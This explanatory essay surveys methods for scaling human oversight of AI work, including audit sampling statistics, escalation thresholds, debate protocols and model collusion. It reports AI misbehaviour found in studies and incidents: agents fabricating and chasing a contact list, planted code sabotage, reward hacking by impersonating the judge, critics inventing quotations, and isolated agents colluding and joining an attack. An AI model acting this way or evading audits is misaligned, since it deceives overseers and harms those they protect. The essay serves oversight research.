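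Reviewers need the authority to stop the work as well as the time to read it. Reid and colleagues describe four AI agents that were organising an event in 2025 and spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that one of the agents had made up. People repeatedly told them that the list did not exist, but the agents kept searching until somebody stopped them.

To measure how many errors reviewers miss because of overload, Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known faults into the approval queue and comparing the number caught under a normal load with the number caught when reviewers have enough time. If reviewers caught 90 of 100 planted faults with enough time but only 60 in a normal week, 30 of the 40 misses would be due to the load, and more reviewers or less output could prevent them. Catching the other ten would require better tools or more expert reviewers.

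## Checking a sample instead of everything

An organisation that can't pay people to check everything can have them check a random sample and accept the rest unchecked. Checking a tenth of the 781 nodes takes about 6.5 hours, compared with 65 hours for all of them. In the earlier example where review was half of a 10% human share, checking only a tenth of the outputs would raise the maximum speed-up from 10 times to about 18 times. The drawback is that some faults will remain in the outputs nobody reads.

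### What a 10% audit finds

Suppose people check a fraction *q* of the outputs, chosen at random, and *r* is the reviewer sensitivity, the probability that a reviewer who looks at a faulty output recognises the fault. The audit then catches any particular fault with probability *qr*. If there are *k* independent faults, they all escape with probability (1 − *qr*)ᵏ, so

probability of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *qr*)ᵏ.

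The table applies this to the tree of 781 nodes, at five minutes a check.

| Faults in the tree | Chance that a 10% audit catches any, *r* = 1 | Same audit, *r* = 0.7 | Review hours for a 95% chance, *r* = 1 | Review hours, *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% | 62 | Impossible |
| 10 | 65% | 52% | 17 | 24 |
| 50 | Over 99% | 97% | 4 | 5 |

Finding a single fault by sampling takes nearly as long as checking everything. If reviewers miss 30% of the faults they look at, they have only a 70% chance of finding that fault even when they check everything.

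If the tree has ten faults, a 10% audit catches at most one on average and leaves the rest. An audit is therefore mainly useful for showing that faults exist, and somebody has to decide in advance what to do when it finds one, such as checking the whole tree. Audits also work only if the model can't predict which outputs people will read, and the formula fails if models coordinate their faults.

### 30,000 checks without a fault

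Audits can also show how often a model fails. If the true fault rate is *p* and reviewers never miss a fault, *n* random checks all come back clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the fault rate after *n* clean checks.

To support a claim that the fault rate is below 1 in 10,000, reviewers need about 30,000 checks with no faults, which takes 2,500 hours at five minutes each. If they find one fault, they need about 47,000 checks in total for the same assurance. Even at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 per node, about one tree in 13 would contain a fault.

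Veterinary scientists make the same calculation when they want to show that a disease is absent. *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* describes tests on 1,248 stored samples from Thailand and uses the 3/*n* rule for the case with no positives, which would give an upper bound of 0.24% here. Absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal, according to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*.

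Imperfect reviewers weaken the bound. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* gives a formula for animal surveys in which a test finds infections at a rate equal to the prevalence times the test's sensitivity. Likewise, if reviewers catch a fraction *r* of bad outputs, the upper bound after *n* clean checks becomes 3/(*rn*). With *r* = 0.7, 30,000 clean checks support only an upper bound of 1 in 7,000, and reaching 1 in 10,000 takes about 43,000 checks, or nearly 3,600 hours. False alarms add more work, since reviewers who wrongly flagged 1% of good outputs would produce about 300 flags to recheck in 30,000 checks.

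An organisation can estimate *r* by planting faults, but real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones. If no reviewer can recognise a certain kind of fault, *r* is zero for that kind, and no number of clean checks is evidence that it is absent. The bound also covers only the model and kind of work sampled, so it does not carry over to a new model.

### Small errors and irreversible ones

In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

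Sampling suits work where each fault does little harm or can be repaired. If reviewers audit 10% of outputs and catch 70% of the faults in them (*r* = 0.7), about 13 faults get through, on average, before they catch the first. If each fault is a $20 mistake in a customer's refund, the company loses about $260, retrains the model and continues. If each fault deletes the only copy of a database, about 13 databases are permanently lost before reviewers notice the problem.

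Christiano makes the argument more precise with a bound from online learning, the study of systems that learn while they act. Let *T* be the number of decisions, *ρ* the most harm that one decision can do, and *d* the delay, measured in decisions, before training on new results takes effect. The total loss, compared with a well-aligned model, should then be at most on the order of

*ρ* × *d* × √*T*.

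When the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, this bound grows only tenfold, so the bound on loss per decision shrinks. But the bound is useful only if *ρ* × *d* is small compared with the total at stake. Slow review worsens the bound, because a backlog of unread samples lengthens *d*.

The bound has been proved only for a class of simple learning problems that excludes neural networks, though Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks. His argument also needs a training objective that judges decisions well, which he considers the main difficulty. A series of decisions can also be unsafe even when the stakes of each one are small. He describes a world in which safeguards block every sudden change and things still get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

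Irreversible errors need different mathematics. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. Because one failure ends everything, the objective is the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so small risks compound like errors in a long chain of subtasks.

In the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking a mentor for help falls towards zero is provably nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. This holds even if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. If how the mentor acts is also simple enough to learn, the agent can safely let its rate of asking fall towards zero.

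*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to agents that must both avoid disaster and perform well. The guarantee is weak in complicated settings. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the agent's total shortfall over *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). With ten numbers, the guaranteed average shortfall halves only after about four million times as many steps. The proof shows that human help can fade out in principle, but gives little reason to expect this soon.

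### Choosing what to check

Reviewers can find more faults in the same hours if they know where to look. Suppose a risk score rates the 156 nodes that split questions and combine answers as riskier than the 625 at the bottom, and eight of the ten faults are among those 156. With *r* = 0.7, using all 78 checks on those 156 nodes raises the chance of catching at least one fault from 52% to 97%. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists risk-based designs of this kind alongside representative samples.

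This assumes that the score is right. If all ten faults were at the bottom, reviewers would find none of them and would have no reason to doubt the score. Moving 16 of the 78 checks to a random sample of the bottom nodes lowers the 97% to 93%, but it gives reviewers about a one-in-six chance per tree of discovering that the faults are at the bottom. The chance of discovering this at least once grows with the number of trees.

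People can also review only the cases on which two models disagree. If each model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, independently of the other, they disagree on 18% and are both wrong on 1%. A person who settles every disagreement correctly cuts the error rate from 10% to 1% while reviewing less than a fifth of the questions. But if the models share half their errors, they disagree on only 10% and are both wrong on 5%. The reviewer's lighter workload could be mistaken for an improvement, even though five times as many errors get through.

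Organisations can also keep the strictest checks for irreversible actions, as Reid and colleagues advise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that an agent asks a person if its confidence is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set limit. Even a confident agent must therefore ask before deleting a file. The rule assumes that designers can recognise irreversible actions in advance and that there are few enough for people to read properly. It doesn't protect against Christiano's thousand tiny pieces, each of which may be reversible by itself.

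Finally, an organisation can give an agent more freedom as its record builds up. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 faultless checks support a fault rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. This assumes that future work resembles past work. A spotless record of editing documents is weak evidence about moving money, and an agent could behave well to gain more freedom and then misbehave once it has it.

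### When an agent should ask

Several of these rules depend on an agent knowing when it is likely to be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out when such an agent should ask. If it is right with probability *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error, while asking always costs some human labour. Asking is therefore cheaper whenever *p* is below

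1 − (cost of labour / cost of an error).

If an error is four times as bad as having to do a review, the agent should ask when it is less than 75% sure, and the threshold rises to 99.9% if an error is 1,000 times as bad.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predictions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and film preferences. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases, and looked for the accuracy at which the model asked for help half the time. That accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. Without that information, models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

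Instructions helped some models. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error carried four times the penalty of asking, and let it reason for longer, its share of correct decisions to act or ask rose from 65% to 87%. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model to write out the penalty calculation raised its share to almost 100%, even on a kind of task left out of training. But the prompt had supplied the accuracy figure, and without it the model made figures up and got about 84% right. It had learned to apply the threshold for asking, which is easier than learning to judge its own reliability.

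The formula also assumes that the person is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which considers a junior agent that can call on a senior one, replaces the 1 with the helper's reliability, apart from an adjustment for work the junior agent has yet to do. Less reliable reviewers should therefore get fewer questions. If a reviewer is right 90% of the time and an error is four times as bad as asking, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%.

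When many agents share one person, each question also delays the others. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model agents that lack a piece of information and can search for it, ask for it, or continue with other parts of the task. They prove that no ranking based on each agent's own situation is always optimal. An agent with other work to do may do better by asking early, because it can keep working while it waits.

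Wang and colleagues' coordinated policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules for when to ask. The researchers assume that the system knows how likely each search is to succeed and that people's answers are always correct, so real savings could be smaller.

### The Oversight Game

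An agent could also learn when to ask by practising with an overseer. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game in which, at every step, the agent chooses to act or ask while the person chooses to trust or oversee. The person can replace the agent's action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person oversees.

The main theorem gives conditions under which an agent that gains by acting more independently cannot make the person worse off by doing so. The agent's and the person's incentives must fit together in a particular way, and the person must not benefit merely from being asked. Designers can meet both conditions by giving the agent and the person identical rewards that penalize unsafe actions and slightly penalize asking and overseeing. But when their rewards are identical, whatever benefits one benefits the other, so the theorem adds little.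 The hard part is making a real agent's goals match the person's, which the theorem assumes.

In the main experiment, Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model on 114 scenarios in which an assistant used tools such as email and smart locks, and tested them on 30 more. One copy played the agent and the other played the person. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. At these rates, in a ten-step task with two risky steps, it would ask between two and three times on average, instead of at all ten steps.

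This would save a lot of human time, but the experiment left out much of what makes oversight difficult. The designers had marked the risky steps and set the penalties that taught the models to recognise them. Oversight at a risky step always prevented harm, so reviewer sensitivity was in effect 100%, and no real person had to stay alert. The overseer can intervene only when the agent asks, so the design offers no protection against an agent that chooses not to ask. Overman and Bayati intend it for cooperative agents, to complement methods that monitor hostile ones.

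### Caution that adjusts itself

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, don't rely on the agent to ask. The agent proposes several actions and scores them by usefulness, and a panel of weaker models scores them too. Each action gets a penalty Δ, which measures how far the panel's scores for it differ from their scores for a cautious default. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

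usefulness − *λ* × Δ.

After each action, the system receives feedback on whether the action caused a violation and adjusts *λ*, the weight on caution. With a target violation rate of 5% and the step size from the coding experiment, *λ* rises by 0.285 after a violation and falls by 0.015 after a safe action. Nineteen safe actions therefore cancel one violation, which keeps the long-run rate near one in 20. This guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, as long as the default action is always safe and the panel gives every other action at least a slightly different score.

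Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. A coding agent wrote minimal, moderate and thorough patches for each problem, and was secretly instructed to include a security flaw in about half the thorough ones. Ten weaker models reviewed each patch. The last column of the table shows what a lottery between the minimal and thorough patches, without any reviewers, would achieve at the same rate of flawed patches.

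| Policy | Flawed patches accepted | Problems solved | Solved by a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, but at the 5% target it solved only half as many problems as the unrestricted agent. It beat the lottery by at most four problems out of 300, so the panel's judgement contributed little, and most of the control came from adjusting *λ*. That adjustment is still useful, because somebody would have to set the lottery's odds by hand. When Overman and Bayati raised the chance of sabotage from 20% to 80% partway through, the violation rate stayed within about two percentage points of the target.

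Caution reduced the reward less in a text-based adventure game, where ethical choices often earned high rewards. With a target of 15%, the system had violations at 12.7% of steps, compared with 21.5% for an unrestricted agent, and earned about the same reward.

The method requires knowing whether each action caused a violation. In the coding experiment, the researchers knew because they had arranged the flaws. In ordinary use, somebody would have to check, which brings back the human hours the method was meant to save. The guarantee allows for delayed reports and for random errors that cancel out, but missed violations don't cancel out because they all lower the measured rate. If reviewers caught only 70% of violations, a system set to a 5% violation rate would settle at a true rate of about 7%.

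Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions for those. The method has this limitation because its update rule makes the system a little less cautious after every safe action and more cautious only after something has gone wrong.

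## Using models to help people check

Sampling reduces how much people read, and a model can shorten each judgement by showing reviewers where to look. Reviewers who read a long piece of work from start to finish spend most of their time on parts with nothing wrong. If a model writes a critique pointing to a possible flaw, the reviewer only has to decide whether the flaw is real.

### Five nodes instead of 781

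*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate could shorten code review. A coding model submits a large pull request, and a reviewing model claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewing model disputes one step, which depends on a library, and the argument narrows to which version of the library is running in production. A person can look that up without reading the pull request.

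A debate about the tree of 781 nodes would work the same way. One model defends the answer at the top, and its opponent disputes one of the subanswers, then a subanswer of that one, and so on to the bottom. The judge reads one node on each of the five levels, which takes 25 minutes instead of 65 hours. With unlimited reviewers, checking the whole tree would also take 25 minutes, but the debate needs only one judge. It can also expose a single fault that a random 10% audit would miss nine times out of ten.

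All of this depends on the opponent finding the fault. The judge never sees the other 776 nodes, so a fault that the opponent overlooks stays in the answer.

### What the theory promises

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate the least that a judge has to read. Suppose a calculation has *s* steps, each of which combines two earlier values into a yes or a no. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other names a step that is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, which takes log₂ *s* bits, then its result and the two values that went into it. The total is at most

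log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

The judge has to read 23 bits for a calculation of about a million steps and 33 bits for one of about a billion. No debate can do much better, because if an answer depends on all *n* bits of a question, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. The debaters still have to write out the whole calculation, so only the judge saves time.

This result assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who can check any step by applying a known rule. Many real disputes depend on human judgement instead. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) count how many such judgements a debate needs. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the number is constant, however long the task is. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself requires, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited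 computing power.

People are not that consistent, so a second version of the method allows for noise. In one example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because its method is flawed. The model has to estimate what share of people would agree, say three quarters. If its opponent objects, human raters judge the study, and the model wins if close to three quarters of them agree.

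The number of judgements is then proportional to *K*², where *K* measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in human opinion. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K* points. In the worst case *K* grows with the length of the task, and the saving disappears.

A constant number can also be very large. The published method settles a dispute with 192 × *d*² × log 100 judgements, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. With *K* = 1, that is about 20 million judgements, and the honest side is still guaranteed to win only 60% of the time. A practical method may need far fewer, because constants in proofs are often much larger than necessary. But the theorem shows only that human effort stops growing with the task, not that people could supply that much of it.

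The theorem makes two demanding assumptions about the models. They must predict human judgements very accurately, and be able to write out their full argument in steps that a patient person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument can be far too long to write even when the model's own reasoning is short. For a pull request, the model would have to document why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

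### Flaws that neither side can find

A debate that expands only the disputed branch of the tree avoids writing out the rest. But after testing debate with human debaters and judges, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 (presented in audio form as BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had no fix for these obfuscated arguments, and thought the problem might limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

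Suppose, for example, that a dishonest debater claims a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime and learn that the claim is false, but finding the factors would take far too long. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into five ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent has to choose which range to dispute, then which part of that range, without knowing where the factors are.

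In the tree of 781 nodes, an opponent who guessed at every level would reach a single faulty bottom node once in 625 debates. In the other 624, the judge would spend 25 minutes checking sound steps and then accept a wrong answer. A judge who instead rejected every argument that might contain a hidden flaw would reject many correct arguments too.

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, turns the opponent into an estimator. A prover splits the question into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. A person judges only the last small claim. The prover gets a larger reward for correctly identifying larger errors in the estimates.

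If one of five subclaims is false and neither model can identify it, the estimator can give each an 80% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is wrong by only 20 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way at each level, the error falls to 4 points after two levels and 0.16 points after four. So the prover gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't locate itself.

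An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subclaim it uses and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only a small doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρ* × *ε* of changing, for some modest number *ρ*.

Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4. If a conclusion needs all of 100 subclaims to be true, *ρ* is 100, and a 1% doubt about each could be enough to make the conclusion false. Making the method safe therefore makes it less capable, because it rejects correct arguments of this kind if the prover can't find a more stable version.

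An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's current authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected text dates from July 2026. The theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, but not that ordinary training would find it.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They propose methods in which a single model proves its work to the judge. One of these works when the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction *ε* of the human judgements behind it were wrong. The judge then needs to make on the order of 1/*ε* judgements, however many the task involves. If *ε* is 1%, that is roughly 100 judgements.

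If one wrong judgement could change the answer, a single-model method may have to check every judgement. Chen and colleagues suggest making answers more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority view, but this uses more human time. Everything except the human judgements must also be an exactly specified calculation, and few plans written in ordinary language meet that requirement.

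### When a critic helps a weaker judge

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly test simpler debates than the theory describes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic helps a weak model recognise a stronger model's mistakes. The stronger model attempted 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model agreed or disagreed with each solution, and the weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the weaker model was given only the stronger model's defence of its own answer.

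The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. It also shows how often, among correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself, without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
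| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, lowering the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

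Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. If the same is true of human judges, replacing a full debate with a single critique would save them most of the reading time. But the result also suggests that a critic could give overloaded reviewers less reason to check the work themselves, as it seems to have done with the two weakest judges.

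### Training against a critic

A judge faces more pressure during training because the model being trained can learn what the judge rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions without access to the correct answers. In the debate version, the model being trained also learned to criticise solutions, and it received a higher reward the less convinced the judge was that the solution was correct.

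Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began adding commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's own written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy then stayed near its peak, whereas it fell in training without a critic. This stability matters most on tasks with no known answers, because developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

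In early runs, however, the critic also exploited the judge's preference for long arguments. Its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising critiques that exceeded a word limit, and tested limits of 50 to 150 words. They think hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training without such restrictions. The limits also leave less room to explain a subtle error, which could matter more on harder tasks.

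The critic still learned some bad habits. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but was not rewarded for doing so, and by late in training it rarely did. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting it to under 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critique brought accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge. Extra rounds seem to help some weak judges in training, although they added nothing with the normal judge here or in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

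Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by another team, in which the solver became more accurate but its critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. They suggest that the math problems in that experiment were too easy for the models. So far, the evidence supports debate training only under careful constraints, on math problems whose answers a program can check.

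### People who defer to the model

None of those judges were human. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested 192 people on questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions alone, then discussed each with a 2023 OpenAI model and could change their answer. They knew the model was usually but not always right. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand.

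People's accuracy rose from about 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, and they spent about seven minutes on each question. But they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers without checking them.

Altogether, people gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, a reviewer sensitivity of about 0.38. This overstates how well they caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to arguing for the right answer. People also gave the wrong answer on roughly 18% of the questions the model had originally answered correctly. With a sensitivity of 0.38 instead of 0.7, a 10% audit of a tree with ten faults would find at least one of them 32% of the time instead of 52%.

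Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which resembles a one-round debate. This made them less inclined to follow the model and more accurate when it was wrong. Overall, they were 73% accurate and the others 69%, but the planned tests showed no significant overall benefit. In a second study, people researched a model's long answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

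An earlier study, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, was more encouraging, finding that people working with a model did better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy will work less well as models come to know more than the people checking them.

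The models in this study are now old. Newer ones may explain themselves better, but they may also be more persuasive when they're wrong. The participants were not experts, so the results apply most directly to people checking work outside their own field, where they need help most.

### A widening gap in ability

Debate is supposed to help a judge who is weaker than the debaters, so it matters how fast its benefits decline as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) tested language models of different abilities in four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat the oversight. It measured ability with Elo, the chess rating system in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about 10 games out of 11. Each model had a general rating and a separate rating for each side of each game.

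They used these ratings to estimate the chance of success when the overseen model's general rating is 400 points above the first trusted overseer's. In their calculation, a trusted model could check a slightly stronger one, which could then help check a still stronger one. They chose the number of steps that gave the highest chance of success.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
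|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate did much better than the other games, because more capable judges became more accurate while more capable debaters gained little. But its 51.7% isn't reassuring, since a coin toss between two sides would be right half the time in a single debate. All four rates fell further when the overseen model was stronger. Adding steps also lowers the chance of success, because every step must succeed.

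In Backdoor Code, attackers improved faster than overseers as general ability increased, the opposite of the trend in debate. More capable models more often produced a working program that contained a flaw, but they did not hide the flaws any better. Real attacks can be much subtler than these. The debate estimate assumes that the debaters oppose each other rather than cooperate against the judge. Engels and colleagues tested only models, so the percentages don't measure how well a person would do.

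### The compute tax

Models that help people check work use extra computation. The compute tax is this extra computation as a share of the computation used to do the task. Elasky and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues each used one model as both solver and critic. If a critique takes about as much computation as the solution, the tax is about 100%, and a model judge would add to it.

Designers can reduce the overhead of debate by leaving out rebuttals, which made no difference to the judge's verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' tests. Replacing the critic with a much smaller model would reduce it further but could remove the benefit, since debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge. Extra computation without a critic did not match debate on the programming problems, even when a second model argued for its own solution.

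Training with a critic also takes longer. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and they used only half of each batch to teach the model to solve problems. Giving the solver and the critic separate weights would double the memory needed.

The computational overhead could be far higher for methods with strong guarantees. In prover-estimator debate, the proof allows the estimator computation proportional to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is about 164,000 for five subclaims and over 10 billion for ten. It is an upper limit, and a trained estimator might need much less, but it is a strong reason to split questions into only a few parts at a time.

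Even a high compute tax can cost much less than human time. Suppose that each node in the tree costs 10 cents of computation and a reviewer costs $60 an hour. Producing the tree costs $78, and having a person check every node costs $3,905. If a critic instead examines every node for 10 cents each, that costs $78, and 25 minutes of human judging costs $25. Checking then costs $103, about 3% of the cost of having a person check every node, even though the compute tax is 100%. For a company that would otherwise have released the work unchecked, the $103 is an added cost.

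### What still waits for a person

The judge has to take the five steps in the tree in order, because each depends on which subanswer the opponent disputes next. More reviewers can't shorten the 25 minutes, although they can judge other debates at the same time. To check 100 trees a day, a company would need five or six full-time judges instead of more than 800 reviewers.

Debate does not reduce the time people spend deciding what they want. In the earlier example, where review was half of the 10% human share, debate would therefore raise the maximum speed-up to just under 20 times, about the same as automatic tests could achieve.

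People also have to check the model that helps them. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing in advance whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and whether the judge actually checks the critic's claims. By the 3/*n* rule, a critic would have to find all of about 300 planted faults to support a claim that it misses fewer than 1%. If each fault took an hour to prepare and verify, the test would take about 300 hours.

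The time spent testing a critic is spread over everything it later checks, but the test has to come before anyone relies on it. A new version of either the critic or the model it checks would require another test. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models write better critiques but also produce work that is harder to criticise, so a critic that passed the test on one model's work may fail on its successor's. The test also requires faults that people can recognise with certainty, which makes it hard to run on questions where experts disagree.

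## Secret coordination between models

A critic that finds every planted fault may still fail to report real ones if it shares the blind spots of the model it checks, or if the two models collude. Collusion is coordination between models that defeats a check that relies on them acting independently.

Splitting a task and cross-checking the results both depend on the assumption that the models don't secretly coordinate. A worker that sees only one node of the tree can't steer the whole answer, and a checker is trustworthy only if it has no stake in the worker's success. Debate goes further and rewards the opponent for finding faults. If copies of one model play all these roles, their shared training means they will probably miss many of the same things and will have in common any unintended aim it produced.

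Copies of a model can make the same mistake without communicating. They can also coordinate in plain language that nobody reads, or use steganography, hiding a message in text that looks ordinary to whoever checks it. Shared mistakes and unread messages are enough to defeat many designs, even without steganography.

### Mistakes that copies share

If three checkers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.8% of faults. If the checkers are instead copies of one model, and half of each copy's misses come from a shared blind spot, every copy misses the same 10% of faults, and the three together miss just over 10%. Adding more copies can't bring that figure below 10%. In trees with ten faults each, the copies would leave an average of about one fault per tree, whereas independent checkers would leave a fault in only about one tree in 12.

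These figures are only illustrative, and the real overlap has to be measured for each pair of models. Planted faults may not reveal it, because a fault that a person invents may fall outside the models' shared blind spot. A better test would use the worker model's own mistakes, but experts would first have to find them without that model's help.

Shared aims could also produce coordination without any messages. A model might leave a flaw on purpose and predict that its copy, having the same aims, will let it through. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) treats collusion through shared incentives as a separate form, in which the messages stay neutral and contain nothing for a monitor to find. Wei Dai expected shared aims to remove most of the inefficiency from a tree of copies, but they would also remove the conflict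 of interest that makes one copy a useful check on another.

### Messages that nobody reads

In July 2026, about 1,200 test agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's investigation for the evaluation group METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

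A tree that relies on isolation would lose that protection if its workers found such a channel, even if they wrote in plain English.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, tested what agents do with a private channel. They gave teams of agents cooperative tasks, such as assigning software work or transferring hospital patients, and let two members exchange messages that the others couldn't see. To measure collusion in actions, they calculated each agent's shortfall from the best result it could have had, given everyone else's choices, and checked whether the pair's shortfall was smaller than the others'. To measure collusion in words, they had a model read the messages and score them from 0 to 5. The table compares how 19 models behaved with and without the private channel.

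| Condition | Pair's advantage over the others rose | Message score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 of 19 models | 2 of 19 |
| Private channel and an instruction to maximise the pair's joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

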